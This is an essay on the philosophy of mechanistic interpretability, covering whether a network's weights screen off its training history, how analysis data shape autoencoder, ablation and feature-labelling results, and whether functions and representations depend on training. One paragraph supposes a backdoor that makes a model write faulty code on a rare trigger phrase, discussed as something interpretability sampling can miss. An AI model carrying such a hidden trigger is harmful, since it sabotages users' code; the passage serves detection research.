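It may not be possible to simplify a large language model like this. Woodward borrows the term "model chaos" from the physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, who used it for a world in which small details always matter, so that modeling a bulldozer would require modeling its quarks. If a network were like that, its weights would determine everything it did, but nobody could use them to explain its behavior. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording suspect that many networks can't be compressed, so they look for short descriptions in the architecture, the objective and the learning rule instead.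 If they are right, people might learn more about a network from an account of its training than from any account of its weights, even though the weights screen off the training.

### Facts outside the conclusion

Woodward notes that, once another factor is known, a factor can be irrelevant to explaining one thing but still relevant to explaining another. Once a network's weights are known, its training history adds nothing to an explanation of its output, but it still helps explain why the network has those weights.

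Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, discuss a case that involves facts about both a model's training and its internal workings. CLIP is an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied a given image on the internet. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. Researchers who examined the model found units that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. This finding made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

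The units explain why CLIP answered "phone" rather than "apple", but not why CLIP has such units. It may have them because it was trained to match photographs with their accompanying text. Writing that is visible in a photograph probably often appears in that text too, so a model that can read has an advantage at the task. This is only a conjecture, and studying CLIP's finished weights would not confirm it.

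Kästner and Crook want interpretability to explain the functional organisation of trained systems, meaning the structure that emerged in training rather than the architecture that programmers specified. A defender of the screening-off argument can agree with them and treat how that structure emerged as a separate, etiological question. But the conclusion then no longer applies to everything people might mean by explaining a network.

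### Networks that go on learning

The equation treats the weights as fixed, but the weights of some systems keep changing after release. In September 2025 the company behind the code editor Cursor described how it trains its autocomplete model on whether users accept or reject the model's suggestions, and releases new versions throughout the day. A programmer who types the same half-finished line in the morning and in the afternoon may get different suggestions.

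Adding a time t to each term repairs the equation:

P(yₜ | xₜ, weightsₜ, history) = P(yₜ | xₜ, weightsₜ).

The weights in use at time t screen off everything that came before, so they are still enough to account for any single suggestion. Explaining why the suggestions changed between morning and afternoon also requires the users' feedback and the rule that turned it into new weights. If we count the learning as part of what the system does, the objective and the optimiser are working parts of the system, and even a constitutive explanation has to describe them.

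Fewer systems are exceptions of this sort than their users might think. Many chatbots that seem to remember a user keep notes as text and insert them into later inputs. The notes are part of the input x, and the weights stay the same.

### Where an explanation that includes training would stop

The opposite view, that no explanation of behaviour is complete without the training history, faces a regress because the training data have causes too. People wrote the text on which GPT-2 trained, in a language with its own long history, and other people decided which web pages to collect. If the data belong in the explanation because they helped to cause the weights, then their own causes seem to belong there too, and the explanation would soon grow into Railton's ideal text.

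Explanations that move down into smaller and smaller parts face a similar regress. Rabiza says that scientists end it in practice by stopping at components their discipline treats as fundamental or unproblematic, so an account of a circuit in a network doesn't have to go down to transistors. Someone who wants training included could stop at the data set, which machine learning researchers normally take as given. But researchers who study circuits take the weights as given, so disciplinary habit is no reason to prefer either stopping point.

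Conditional irrelevance gives a better answer. Suppose that we want to explain why a network has the weights it has. The architecture, data, objective, optimiser, starting weights and order of the examples together determine them, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Call all of this the training run. Then

P(weights | training run, origin of the data) = P(weights | training run).

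Who wrote the text, and why, makes no further difference. An explanation of the weights can therefore stop at the training run for the same reason that an explanation of the output can stop at the weights. Explaining why the data contain what they do would require going back further. Woodward likewise identifies the choice of what to explain as an important limit on what an explanation should include.

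The regress therefore defeats the argument that training belongs in an explanation of behaviour simply because it is a cause of that behaviour. It doesn't affect Saphra's worry that the final weights alone may mislead researchers about what the structures in them are for, since that could be true however far back the causes go.

### Causes and background conditions

Deciding which causes to mention is an old problem. When a dropped cigarette starts a forest fire, oxygen is as necessary as the cigarette, yet people say the cigarette caused the fire. John Stuart Mill asked what, apart from our own interests, could justify singling out some causes and treating the others as background. Waters (2007) took up the question for biology in *Causes that Make a Difference*. Geneticists explain traits by genes and leave the rest of the cell in the background, although traits could not develop without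 it.

Waters answered with the notion of an actual difference maker. Ward (2023), in *Explaining Individual Differences*, sets out his definition. X is an actual difference maker for Y in a population if

- X causes Y,
- Y actually varies in the population,
- the causal relationship holds in at least some of the circumstances found there, and
- the actual variation in X accounts for part of the variation in Y.

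Ward's example is skin damage from the sun. People differ in how much sun they get, how much melanin they have and how much sunscreen they use, and these differences account for part of the variation in damage. The sun's total ultraviolet output also causes the damage, but it is the same for everyone, so it explains none of the variation.

Training data can explain the differences between some networks but not others. A random seed is the number from which a computer generates a network's starting weights and, usually, the order of its training examples. When networks differ only in their seeds, the data helped to shape all of them but don't explain any differences between them. Gross and colleagues' 151 transformers were all trained on the same task, so the task can't explain why attention depended on size more neatly in some than in others. When networks are trained on different data, the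 data may explain a great deal. A transformer that learned subtraction modulo 113 would give different answers from the addition network because of the examples it had seen.

This conclusion is about differences between networks, not about how any one of them developed. Tabery (2007) makes this distinction for depression. Some biologists study the mechanisms by which a person develops it, and others study why some people develop it and others don't. Even if the training data explain none of the differences between two networks trained from different seeds, the data still helped produce both.

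By Waters's criterion, the weights can be background too. When a trained network runs on many inputs, its weights stay the same, so only the inputs are actual difference makers for the outputs. The weights or components become difference makers when researchers compare several networks, or ablate parts of one network and compare the altered versions. Those versions all share a single training history, so an ablation study can show that an attention head matters to the output, but not that the history does.

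The choice of population therefore largely determines which causes count as actual difference makers. Northcott raises this objection in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?* (2009). In a classic experiment with fruit flies, eye colour varied because one gene varied. The lack of a certain protein might also have changed the eye colour, but every fly in the experiment had it. If some had lacked it, the protein would have been an actual difference maker as well. Northcott agrees that once someone has chosen a population and an effect, the facts determine which causes make a difference. But he argues that the choice of population already restricts which causes can vary, so the researchers' interests still help to pick out the cause. In the same way, researchers who agree about every network will count the training data as a cause if they compare networks trained on different data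 sets, but as background if they compare networks trained from different seeds.

Ward rejects actual difference making as an account of what explains variation. She proposes that a cause explains variation if intervening on it could reduce the variation. By this standard, the training data might help explain differences between networks trained from different seeds, even though every network has the same data. If a larger training set would make the networks more alike, the small size of the existing set partly explains why they differ.

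Waters used a second criterion, specificity, for cases with several actual difference makers. A cause is specific if it can take many finely graded values and each produces a different effect, as changes in a DNA sequence produce corresponding changes in RNA. A network's weights are specific causes of its outputs. The training data are fairly specific causes of the weights, since different examples push the weights in different directions. The electricity supply is much less specific, because it mostly determines only whether training happens. Specificity therefore gives someone who wants to include the data in an explanation a reason to leave out the electricity supply.

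Farrell, in *Causal selection in context*, doubts that specificity is valuable for explanation in itself. Genetics succeeded for many reasons, including technological and social ones. Philosophers who looked for good explanations in biology therefore found a disproportionate number of genetic ones, and they mistook specificity, a common property of genes, for a mark of good explanation. Interpretability may have a similar bias. Many developers release a model's weights but not its training data, and ablating a head takes seconds, while retraining a large model can cost millions of dollars. Researchers may treat weights as the cause and training as the background partly because weights are easier to obtain and change.

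## Where data enter the interpretability methods

Someone who thinks the weights are enough to explain a network's behaviour still has to run the network on inputs to find the explanation. The inputs researchers choose for this form the analysis distribution, which may differ from the training distribution.

A finding depends on the analysis distribution if it would change when researchers ran the same network on different inputs. It depends on the training distribution if researchers need to know something about the training examples to obtain or state it. Nanda and colleagues could run the addition network on all 12,769 pairs, so no inputs were left that could change their account of it. But to report that the network generalises, they had to know which 30% of the pairs it had trained on.

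Nobody can run a language model on every possible text. GPT-2 divides text into words and word fragments called tokens. It has 50,257 of them, so there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences of five tokens. Researchers therefore have to work with samples, and the choice of sample affects several of their methods.

### The sparse autoencoder's loss

A sparse autoencoder's loss compares one activation with its reconstruction, but training minimises the average of that loss over a large sample. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the average as an expectation, E. With the activation h, its reconstruction ĥ and the dictionary amounts z all depending on the input x, the quantity is

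L = E[ ‖h(x) − ĥ(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁ ], with x drawn from D.

Here ‖z(x)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and D is the analysis distribution. The formula includes D, so the same network can yield different dictionaries on different samples, but it does not include the network's training objective or training data.

Averaging the reconstruction error over a sample gives more weight to features that are common in it. If a feature adds a vector of length a to the activation on a fraction p of the inputs, leaving it out of the dictionary adds roughly p·a² to the average error. Omitting a feature that occurs on one input in 100 therefore adds 1,000 times as much error as omitting an equally large one that occurs on one input in 100,000.

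Korznikov and colleagues measured this effect on artificial activations built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each activation. When some directions were up to 20,000 times as common as others, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries for each input, recovered 43%. All four found almost exclusively the most common directions, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance.

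When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so its drop to 43% came from the unequal frequencies. The other types did badly even then, and one found only 3 of the 3,200 directions, so their failure must also have another cause. The test leaves out the tendency of features in real networks to occur together. Still, the test gives a reason to expect that a dictionary trained on English web pages will lack features that a model uses only for Basque, even if they are important there.

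### The averages in ablation

Ablation often replaces a component's activation by an average, and an average has to be over something. Let c(x) be the activation of a component on input x, and M a measure of the network's output. The average effect of ablating the component is

E[ M(x) − M(x, with c set to μ) ], with x drawn from D,

where μ = E[ c(x′) ], with x′ drawn from R.

Researchers test the network on one set of inputs, D, and compute the replacement value from another, R. For R, Wang and colleagues used sentences like those GPT-2 had to complete, but with three unrelated names.

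A different choice of R could have given a different circuit. For example, a head might output 5 on every sentence of this type, whichever name occurs twice, but average 1 over ordinary web pages. If R consists of similar sentences, ablation leaves the output at 5 and the head seems irrelevant, but if R consists of web pages, ablation changes the output to 1 and may ruin the model's answers.

Both results would be valid, because the choice of R determines which contrast, in van Fraassen's sense, is being explained. Researchers who use similar sentences learn why GPT-2 prefers one name to the other, while those who use web pages also learn which heads detect that the sentence calls for a name.

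Replacing the activation with zero does not require R, but the measured effect still depends on D. The activation may also never be zero in ordinary use, and checking this requires running the network on ordinary inputs.

### Naming a feature by its examples

Researchers usually name a neuron or direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most. For a direction v and a set of inputs S, these are the inputs x in S with the largest dot product h(x)·v, where h(x) is the network's activation vector on x. These inputs, and therefore the name, depend on S as well as on the network.

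*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave an early warning about this. The researchers looked at neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The questions from the website Quora that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most began with a date and reported an event. The sentences from novels that did so described someone taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Each dataset suggested a different, clear label for the neuron, although BERT's weights were the same throughout.

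To find out how common such cases were, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected 624,712 sentences from four data sets and asked annotators to look for patterns in groups of ten sentences. Each group contained either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in activation space, or random sentences. The annotators did not know whether a group contained top sentences or random ones.

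Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the groups of top sentences for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the groups of random sentences. Across the four data sets, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Since random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, such a pattern is poor evidence that a neuron has a special role.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Similar sentences have similar activations, and the four data sets occupy largely separate regions. The sentences furthest along a direction therefore tend to be close together, so they have something in common whatever the direction encodes. Annotators' readiness to see patterns probably contributed too.

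Some directions had a more stable meaning. The researchers checked whether a common word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron and word pairs in each data set, and for 1.9% in all four, which is still far above chance.

Analysing BERT on its own training data would not by itself have prevented the illusion. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of novels, and neuron 221 showed different patterns on text from each. Researchers needed to sample both sources and look beyond the top ten sentences.

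Language models now do most of the labelling, but the procedure is similar. Korznikov and colleagues gave a model up to 15 text sequences that strongly activated a dictionary entry and asked for a short description. Another copy of the model then used the description to tell 50 activating sequences from 50 others. If all the sequences come from one corpus, a high score is evidence that the description fits that corpus, but the description may still fail on another.

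### Autoencoders on random networks

Some of the structure that researchers find in activations may come from the input text, not from anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this with Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens from RedPajama, a public text collection. Pythia had trained on a different collection, the Pile.

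The researchers compared five versions of each model. The embeddings in the table are the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input.

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights | Label scores in the larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | High |
| Randomised except embeddings | Trained | Random | Similar to trained |
| Fully randomised | Random, but fixed for each token | Random | Similar to trained |
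| Before training | Starting values | Starting values | Similar to trained |
| Control | New noise each time a token occurs | Trained | Near chance |

A language model scored the labels by reading each dictionary entry's description and judging which highlighted tokens had really activated the entry. The scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped in the larger models and were further apart in the smallest ones. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which autoencoders clearly separated trained from random networks, including one on one-layer transformers and another on transformers that play chess.

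Comparing the control with the randomised models helps to locate the source of the labels. Labelling failed in the control, which had trained weights but no consistent link between a token and its embedding, yet succeeded in the randomised models, which received consistent text but had no learned computation.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that each input is a sum of a few directions out of many, plus some noise:

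x = Fz + ε.

The columns of F are the directions, z is a list of amounts that are mostly zero, and ε is the noise. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WF)z + Wε.

The directions have changed, but the sparse list z is the same, so an autoencoder can still find it. Text plausibly has this structure because any particular word is absent from most sentences. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random nonlinear networks can make their inputs look even sparser. They leave open which effect explains the results for Pythia.

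The dictionaries differed in ways that the average label scores did not reflect. Entries from randomised models mostly responded to one or a few tokens. One responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark", but the labelling model described it as responding to nouns for people or things with authority. In trained models, entries from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these entries had accurate descriptions.

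Heap and colleagues show that a high average label score is not evidence of learning. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing learned in trained models. To credit a feature to learning, researchers should at least compare the trained network with an untrained one on the same text. That comparison requires the architecture and a sample of text, but not the training data.

Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the language model trained and making the autoencoder partly random. They kept every dictionary direction close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for their labels, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of causal editing, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French, they scored 0.73, against 0.72 for ordinary ones.

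These directions were only partly random, because a direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part of length 0.6. When the researchers froze the directions completely, editing scores for one type of autoencoder fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. In another type, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Learning the directions evidently helps, although the usual scores barely differ between a fully and a partly learned dictionary.

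### The same data, another seed

An autoencoder has its own random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same network, Meta's Llama 3 8B, and the same data, changing only the seed that produces those weights. In a dictionary of about 131,000 entries, only 30% of the features recurred across seeds. They found differences across seeds in three language models and on two data sets.

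The network, its training history and the analysis data were all fixed, so the differences must come from the method. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up activation space, not as a complete list of the features the network truly uses. TopK autoencoders, which did best on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, were less consistent here than an older type.

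The unstable features may still reflect something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

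Yet the unstable features reflected low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across seeds. Training with different seeds may recover the same subspace but divide it into different features. If so, the subspace is a better candidate for a fact about the network's activations on that text than any single dictionary entry within it.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that treating variation between seeds as noise is a decision about what to explain. That decision is easy to defend for an autoencoder's seed, which belongs to the researchers' tool, but less so for the network's own seed, which helped produce the weights under study.

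### Many explanations of one small network

Even exhaustive testing might not lead researchers to a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check every possible circuit.

One study found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were about 536 ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. Across all the circuits, there were more than 45,000 such readings.

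Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, from algorithm to network. One way to compute XOR is to check that A or B is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for A without B, check for B without A, and accept either. For each algorithm, they looked for neurons that could carry out the intermediate steps. They tested each candidate by activation patching, comparing the network's output with the algorithm's after the same swap. Both algorithms had placements in the network that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

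Part of the ambiguity can come from states that the network never enters. Suppose that one neuron computes "A or B", another computes "not both", and a third combines their outputs. The first two never both output 0, since "A or B" is 0 only when A and B are both 0, and then "not both" is 1. The third neuron could be either an AND gate or a gate that outputs 1 when its inputs are equal, because these gates differ only when both inputs are 0.

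Running the network on more examples would not distinguish these readings, because all four combinations of A and B are already in use. Swapping activations between runs can create the missing combination and rule out one of the gates. But all 159 placements passed tests that used such swaps, so interventions don't fully remove the ambiguity.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

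The training distribution had some influence on these numbers. Across 100 networks, those trained on a more even mix of the four inputs tended to have fewer valid circuits but more readings of each. The number of algorithms that fitted a network did not change measurably. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations for networks that computed a logic gate by chance, with no training. These networks are tiny, real versions of the coin-toss network, and they show that the ambiguity doesn't require training.

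The counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree, because two circuits count as different if one contains a single extra neuron. It is also uncertain how far results for such small networks carry over to language models. But the two algorithms for XOR do take different intermediate steps, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

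They consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations can be acceptable if each helps people predict and control the network. Accepting this reply means giving up the idea that the weights and the usual tests determine one correct algorithm, but not the weaker claim that researchers can find a useful explanation without knowing the training history.

### Methods that start from the weights

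Several methods reduce the role of samples by analysing the weights directly. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study a layer in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input:

g(x) = (w·x)(v·x).

Because the layer has no other nonlinear step, any weighted sum y of its outputs has the form

y = xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ(qᵢ·x)².

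Q is a symmetric matrix that researchers can compute from the weights. Its eigenvectors qᵢ are perpendicular directions in the input space. The eigenvalues λᵢ give the size and sign of their contributions. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, each eigenvector is an image, and the most important ones often resemble parts of the digit.

A layer that multiplies two inputs, y = x₁x₂, is a simple example. Its decomposition is

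x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

Both terms can be derived from the weights without any data, but how much each one matters depends on the inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in practice, the second term is zero and the layer just squares a number.

Interpreting the result also requires some knowledge of the inputs. An eigenvector in the digit network can be read as an image only because we know that its entries correspond to pixels. In the middle of a language model, the input directions have no obvious meaning. Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to identify features there, which again required sampling activations. The method also requires bilinear layers, but the MLP layers of most language models contain a further nonlinear step.

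Parameter decomposition applies to more kinds of network. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split a network's whole list of weights, θ, into components P₁, P₂ and so on that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ.

Checking this condition requires only the weights, but so many decompositions satisfy it that it is not much use alone. A weight of 5 could be split into 2 + 3, 4 + 1 or 7 − 2. The researchers therefore also want each component to be simple and the network to need as few components as possible for any one input.

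The condition about few components depends on inputs, whereas simplicity is a property of the weights. For each example, the method estimates which components contribute most, runs the network with only those, and penalises any difference from the original output. Training averages this penalty over a data set, as it does for a sparse autoencoder. Two parts of the weights that are always active together in that data set could therefore be grouped into one component, even if other inputs would activate only one of them.

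*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) changed how the method selects components. The new version learns to predict how far each component can be removed on a given input without affecting the output, and tests the predictions by removing components at random within those limits. The method still has to run the network on examples. Both studies mostly used small networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, so the studies are better evidence that the approach can work than that it scales.

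The proofs by Gross and colleagues come closest to using the weights alone. But a guarantee of 95% accuracy applies to a particular distribution of inputs, in their case one that counts every input equally. The guarantee may not hold for someone who mostly uses the network on inputs it gets wrong.

### Data as a probe

Someone who thinks the weights are enough can accept all these uses of data. Astronomers needed a telescope to discover Jupiter's moons, but an explanation of the moons' orbits doesn't mention the telescope. Text may likewise be only an instrument for finding out how a network works.

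The telescope comparison fits the addition network. Nanda and colleagues ran the network on pairs of numbers, but the algorithm they found describes only steps inside it, and anyone can check the algorithm on any mix of those pairs. The comparison fits BERT's neuron 221 less well, because the neuron appears to represent different things on different data sets, which suggests that the choice of data affects the interpretation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test an interpretation on several data sets.

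For other findings, the inputs are part of the claim. Wang and colleagues' circuit achieved 87% of GPT-2's performance on sentences from 15 templates. The figure could be different on other sentences, and both figures could be correct, just as a drug can have different average effects in two groups of patients. Further study of the weights would not remove this dependence on the sentences, so an explanation of that performance has to specify the analysis distribution.

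Using data to find an explanation doesn't imply that the explanation has to specify the training distribution. Heap and colleagues' method produced labels even for networks with no training data, and their autoencoders for the trained Pythia models used different text from Pythia's training data. Researchers do use rough knowledge of the training data to choose a sample. They run language models on ordinary text because the models learned from such text and because almost all random token sequences are gibberish. But they could often make the same choice from knowing how people use the model.

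A sample of inputs can miss behaviour that the training data would help researchers find. Suppose a few training examples taught a model to write faulty code whenever a prompt contains a certain rare phrase. The weights determine this behaviour, but if the sample lacked the phrase, the behaviour would not affect an autoencoder's loss or show up in an ablation study. Researchers with access to the training data could find the phrase and run the model on it. Their account of how the phrase leads to faulty code could still be entirely about the network, even though they used the training data to find the behaviour.

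## Whether functions and representations depend on training history

Interpretability researchers often describe a component by what it is for or what it represents. Wang and colleagues called some of GPT-2's heads "backup name movers", which implies that they are there in case other heads fail. Calling a neuron a curve detector implies that it represents curves. The weights determine everything a component does, but not everything it does is its function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, and most people would say that only the pumping is its function.

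### Two notions of function

In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins defined a part's function as its causal role, the contribution it makes to some capacity of the larger system. Pumping helps explain how blood circulates, so it is a function of the heart. Which capacity matters depends on what someone wants to explain. For example, making sounds is also a function of the heart in an account of how doctors detect a faulty valve by ear.

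Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the main alternative, on which a part's function is its selected effect, the past effect that explains why the part still exists. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) illustrates this with the heart. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood, not by making noise. Selection can also happen within a single life, when learning retains some parts and discards others. On this account, a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, so it is malfunctioning. Cummins's account has more difficulty explaining why a heart that contributes nothing should have that function.

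Wang and colleagues' ablations are evidence of causal roles, such as copying names in the case of the name mover heads. Copying names is the heads' selected effect only if it also lowered the loss during training and so helped to preserve the heads' weights. That is plausible, because names often recur in ordinary text, but experiments on the finished model can't establish it.

The difference between causal role and selected effect is clearer for the backup heads, whose weights are compatible with two training histories. If GPT-2 has these heads because of dropout, as Wang and colleagues suspect, training preserved them because they took over when other heads were off, and backing up is their selected effect. If their ability to take over is a by-product of other work, they have the causal role of backups, but backing up is not their selected effect.

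### Whether gradient descent is a kind of selection

Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts one network, unlike natural selection, which works on a population whose members reproduce at different rates. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that models also form a population, in which the less successful soon become obsolete. But this selects whole models and doesn't explain why a particular head persists within one. Coelho Mollo and Millière instead count training itself as selection through learning, because it stabilises internal states that have useful effects.

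Weight decay makes the comparison more exact. In its simplest form, each update changes a weight θ to

θ − ηg − ηλθ,

where η is the step size, g is the slope of the loss with respect to θ, and λ is the strength of the decay. A weight can settle at a value other than zero only if the two changes cancel, so that g = −λθ. If the loss stopped depending on the weight, g would be zero and the weight would shrink by the same fraction at every update. With ηλ = 0.001, less than one part in 20,000 of it would be left after 10,000 updates. AdamW, the optimiser for the addition network, rescales g but shrinks the weights in the same way.

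A circuit that survives long training with weight decay does so because of its effect on the loss, which is close to what the selected-effect account requires. The lack of a competing population seems to matter little, since the account concerns only why a part persists. Without weight decay, a weight that never affects the loss stays at its random starting value. It persists, but not because of anything it does, so it has no selected function.

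The slope g combines all of a weight's effects on the loss. If a head copies names and also slightly raises the score of commas, only one of these effects may have lowered the loss. Researchers would need to know the objective and something about the data to tell which effect preserved the head and which is a side effect, like the noise a heart makes.

### Why error seems to require a history

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a representation's vehicle from its content and notes that the word "feature" is often used for both. The vehicle is the internal state, such as a neuron's activation or a direction in activation space, and the content is what that state is about, such as curves.

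A system can carry information about something without representing it. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word and can't misrepresent it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) similarly contrasts a rock with a thermometer. Both carry information about temperature, but only the thermometer can give a false reading, because it has the function of indicating temperature.

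The amount of information in a system's internal states doesn't reveal errors either. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a person wearing prisms that shift the visual scene, who at first reaches to the left of objects. This person's internal states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, yet the person still makes errors.

These examples support an argument that representation depends on training history.

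1. Whatever can represent something correctly can also represent it wrongly.
2. A state is wrong only by some standard of what it should have been.
3. A component's causal role is what it actually does, mistakes included, so it provides no such standard.
4. Training can provide one, namely what the component was selected to do.

If a neuron in an image network fires for every cat and every car and nothing else, it may represent cats and misfire on cars, or it may represent "cat or car" and never misfire. In the 1980s the philosopher Jerry Fodor named this ambiguity the disjunction problem, after the logical term for an "or" statement.

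Measuring information favours "cat or car". The information that a neuron's activation h carries about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know h. If a quarter of the images show cats, a quarter show cars and the rest show neither, the neuron carries 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits about whether there is a cat, and 1 − 0 = 1 bit about whether there is a cat or a car. Adding everything that triggers a neuron to its content always gives the best match, so by this measure no neuron ever makes a mistake. If the sample contains no cars, the two contents tie, much as BERT's neuron 221 had a different apparent meaning on each data set.

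Training history can sometimes determine a neuron's function. Suppose a neuron fires on both cats and cars, and developers trained the network to separate cats from everything else, including cars. Firing on cars then raised the loss, and training preserved the neuron because it fired on cats. The function it was selected for is detecting cats, so its firing on cars is an error.

Now suppose the network was trained to recognise many kinds of object, and that later layers combine this neuron with one for wheels to tell cars from cats. Firing on both cats and cars lowered the loss, so neither response is a mistake. The neuron may also be the wrong unit to interpret, since the network could represent cats with one direction and cars with another, both involving this neuron. That would remove the puzzle about the neuron without appealing to training history, but the same puzzle could arise for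 the cat direction if it also responds to cat-shaped cushions.

The hardest case is a neuron that responds to cats and also fires on cars, in a network whose training set had no cars. Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a state represents whatever it came to indicate during a learning period, so a later response to anything else is an error. Critics objected that animals never clearly stop learning, but a network does stop when its developers freeze the weights. They also objected that the neuron would have fired on a car if one had appeared during learning, so it is unclear why only its response to cats should count. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) also places the difficulty for Dretske's account at the learning period. According to Harding, philosophers who follow Neander would usually deny that this neuron misrepresents anything, since it is working as it should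 in an unsuitable environment.

Even a complete record of training may not settle what a network represents. If every cat in the training images was furry, training would have produced the same updates whether it selected for detecting cats or for detecting furry animals of that shape. Harding accepts that when properties occur together in the training data, there may be no fact about which one the network represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that if theories of representational content are scientific theories, which have to explain behaviour, it is a mistake to demand a single exact content.

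### Choosing the standard of error

The argument from error needs a standard, but the standard doesn't have to come from training. Harding takes it from a task that the researcher specifies, consisting of a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- it carries information about the property,
- the system uses that information to perform the task, and
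- the activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding tests whether activations contain information about a property with a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the property from the activations. To test whether the model uses that information, a researcher changes an activation so that probes become less certain about the property, while their predictions about other properties stay nearly the same. The output should then get worse in a way that fits the hypothesis. For example, a model might continue "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time. If making probes less certain about singular and plural in this way makes "is" and "are" equally likely, that is evidence that the model uses the information, but a switch from "is" to "was" would not be.

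To test for misrepresentation, a researcher changes the activation so that it represents the input correctly. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher who suspects that BERT has taken "waltzes" for a verb changes the activation until probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the suspicion was right.

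None of these tests requires the training history, but their results depend on the task, as Harding acknowledges. The neuron that fires for cats and cars can misrepresent a car if the task is to find cats, and represent it correctly if the task is to find either. Two researchers who assume different tasks could therefore correctly reach different conclusions about whether the neuron made a mistake.

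*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about representation less general and so less useful for explanation. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion because, it argues, representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. "BERT failed because it misrepresented something" would indeed explain almost nothing, but Harding's example is more informative because it identifies the property that BERT got wrong and predicts the effect of correcting it.

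In a 2018 book, Nicholas Shea looked for a standard that nobody has to stipulate. In his account, a state represents something when the information it carries helps explain how a system performs a task function. A task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly and that has been stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by the outcome's contribution to an organism's survival. Shea's account therefore depends on a system's history, but that history doesn't have to include evolution.

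Training is the obvious stabilising process for a network, but Harding notes two complications. Modern models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and they can also learn a task from examples in a prompt, with no change to their weights. It is unclear whether this kind of learning stabilises anything. If it does, an activation could gain a function that did not come from training.

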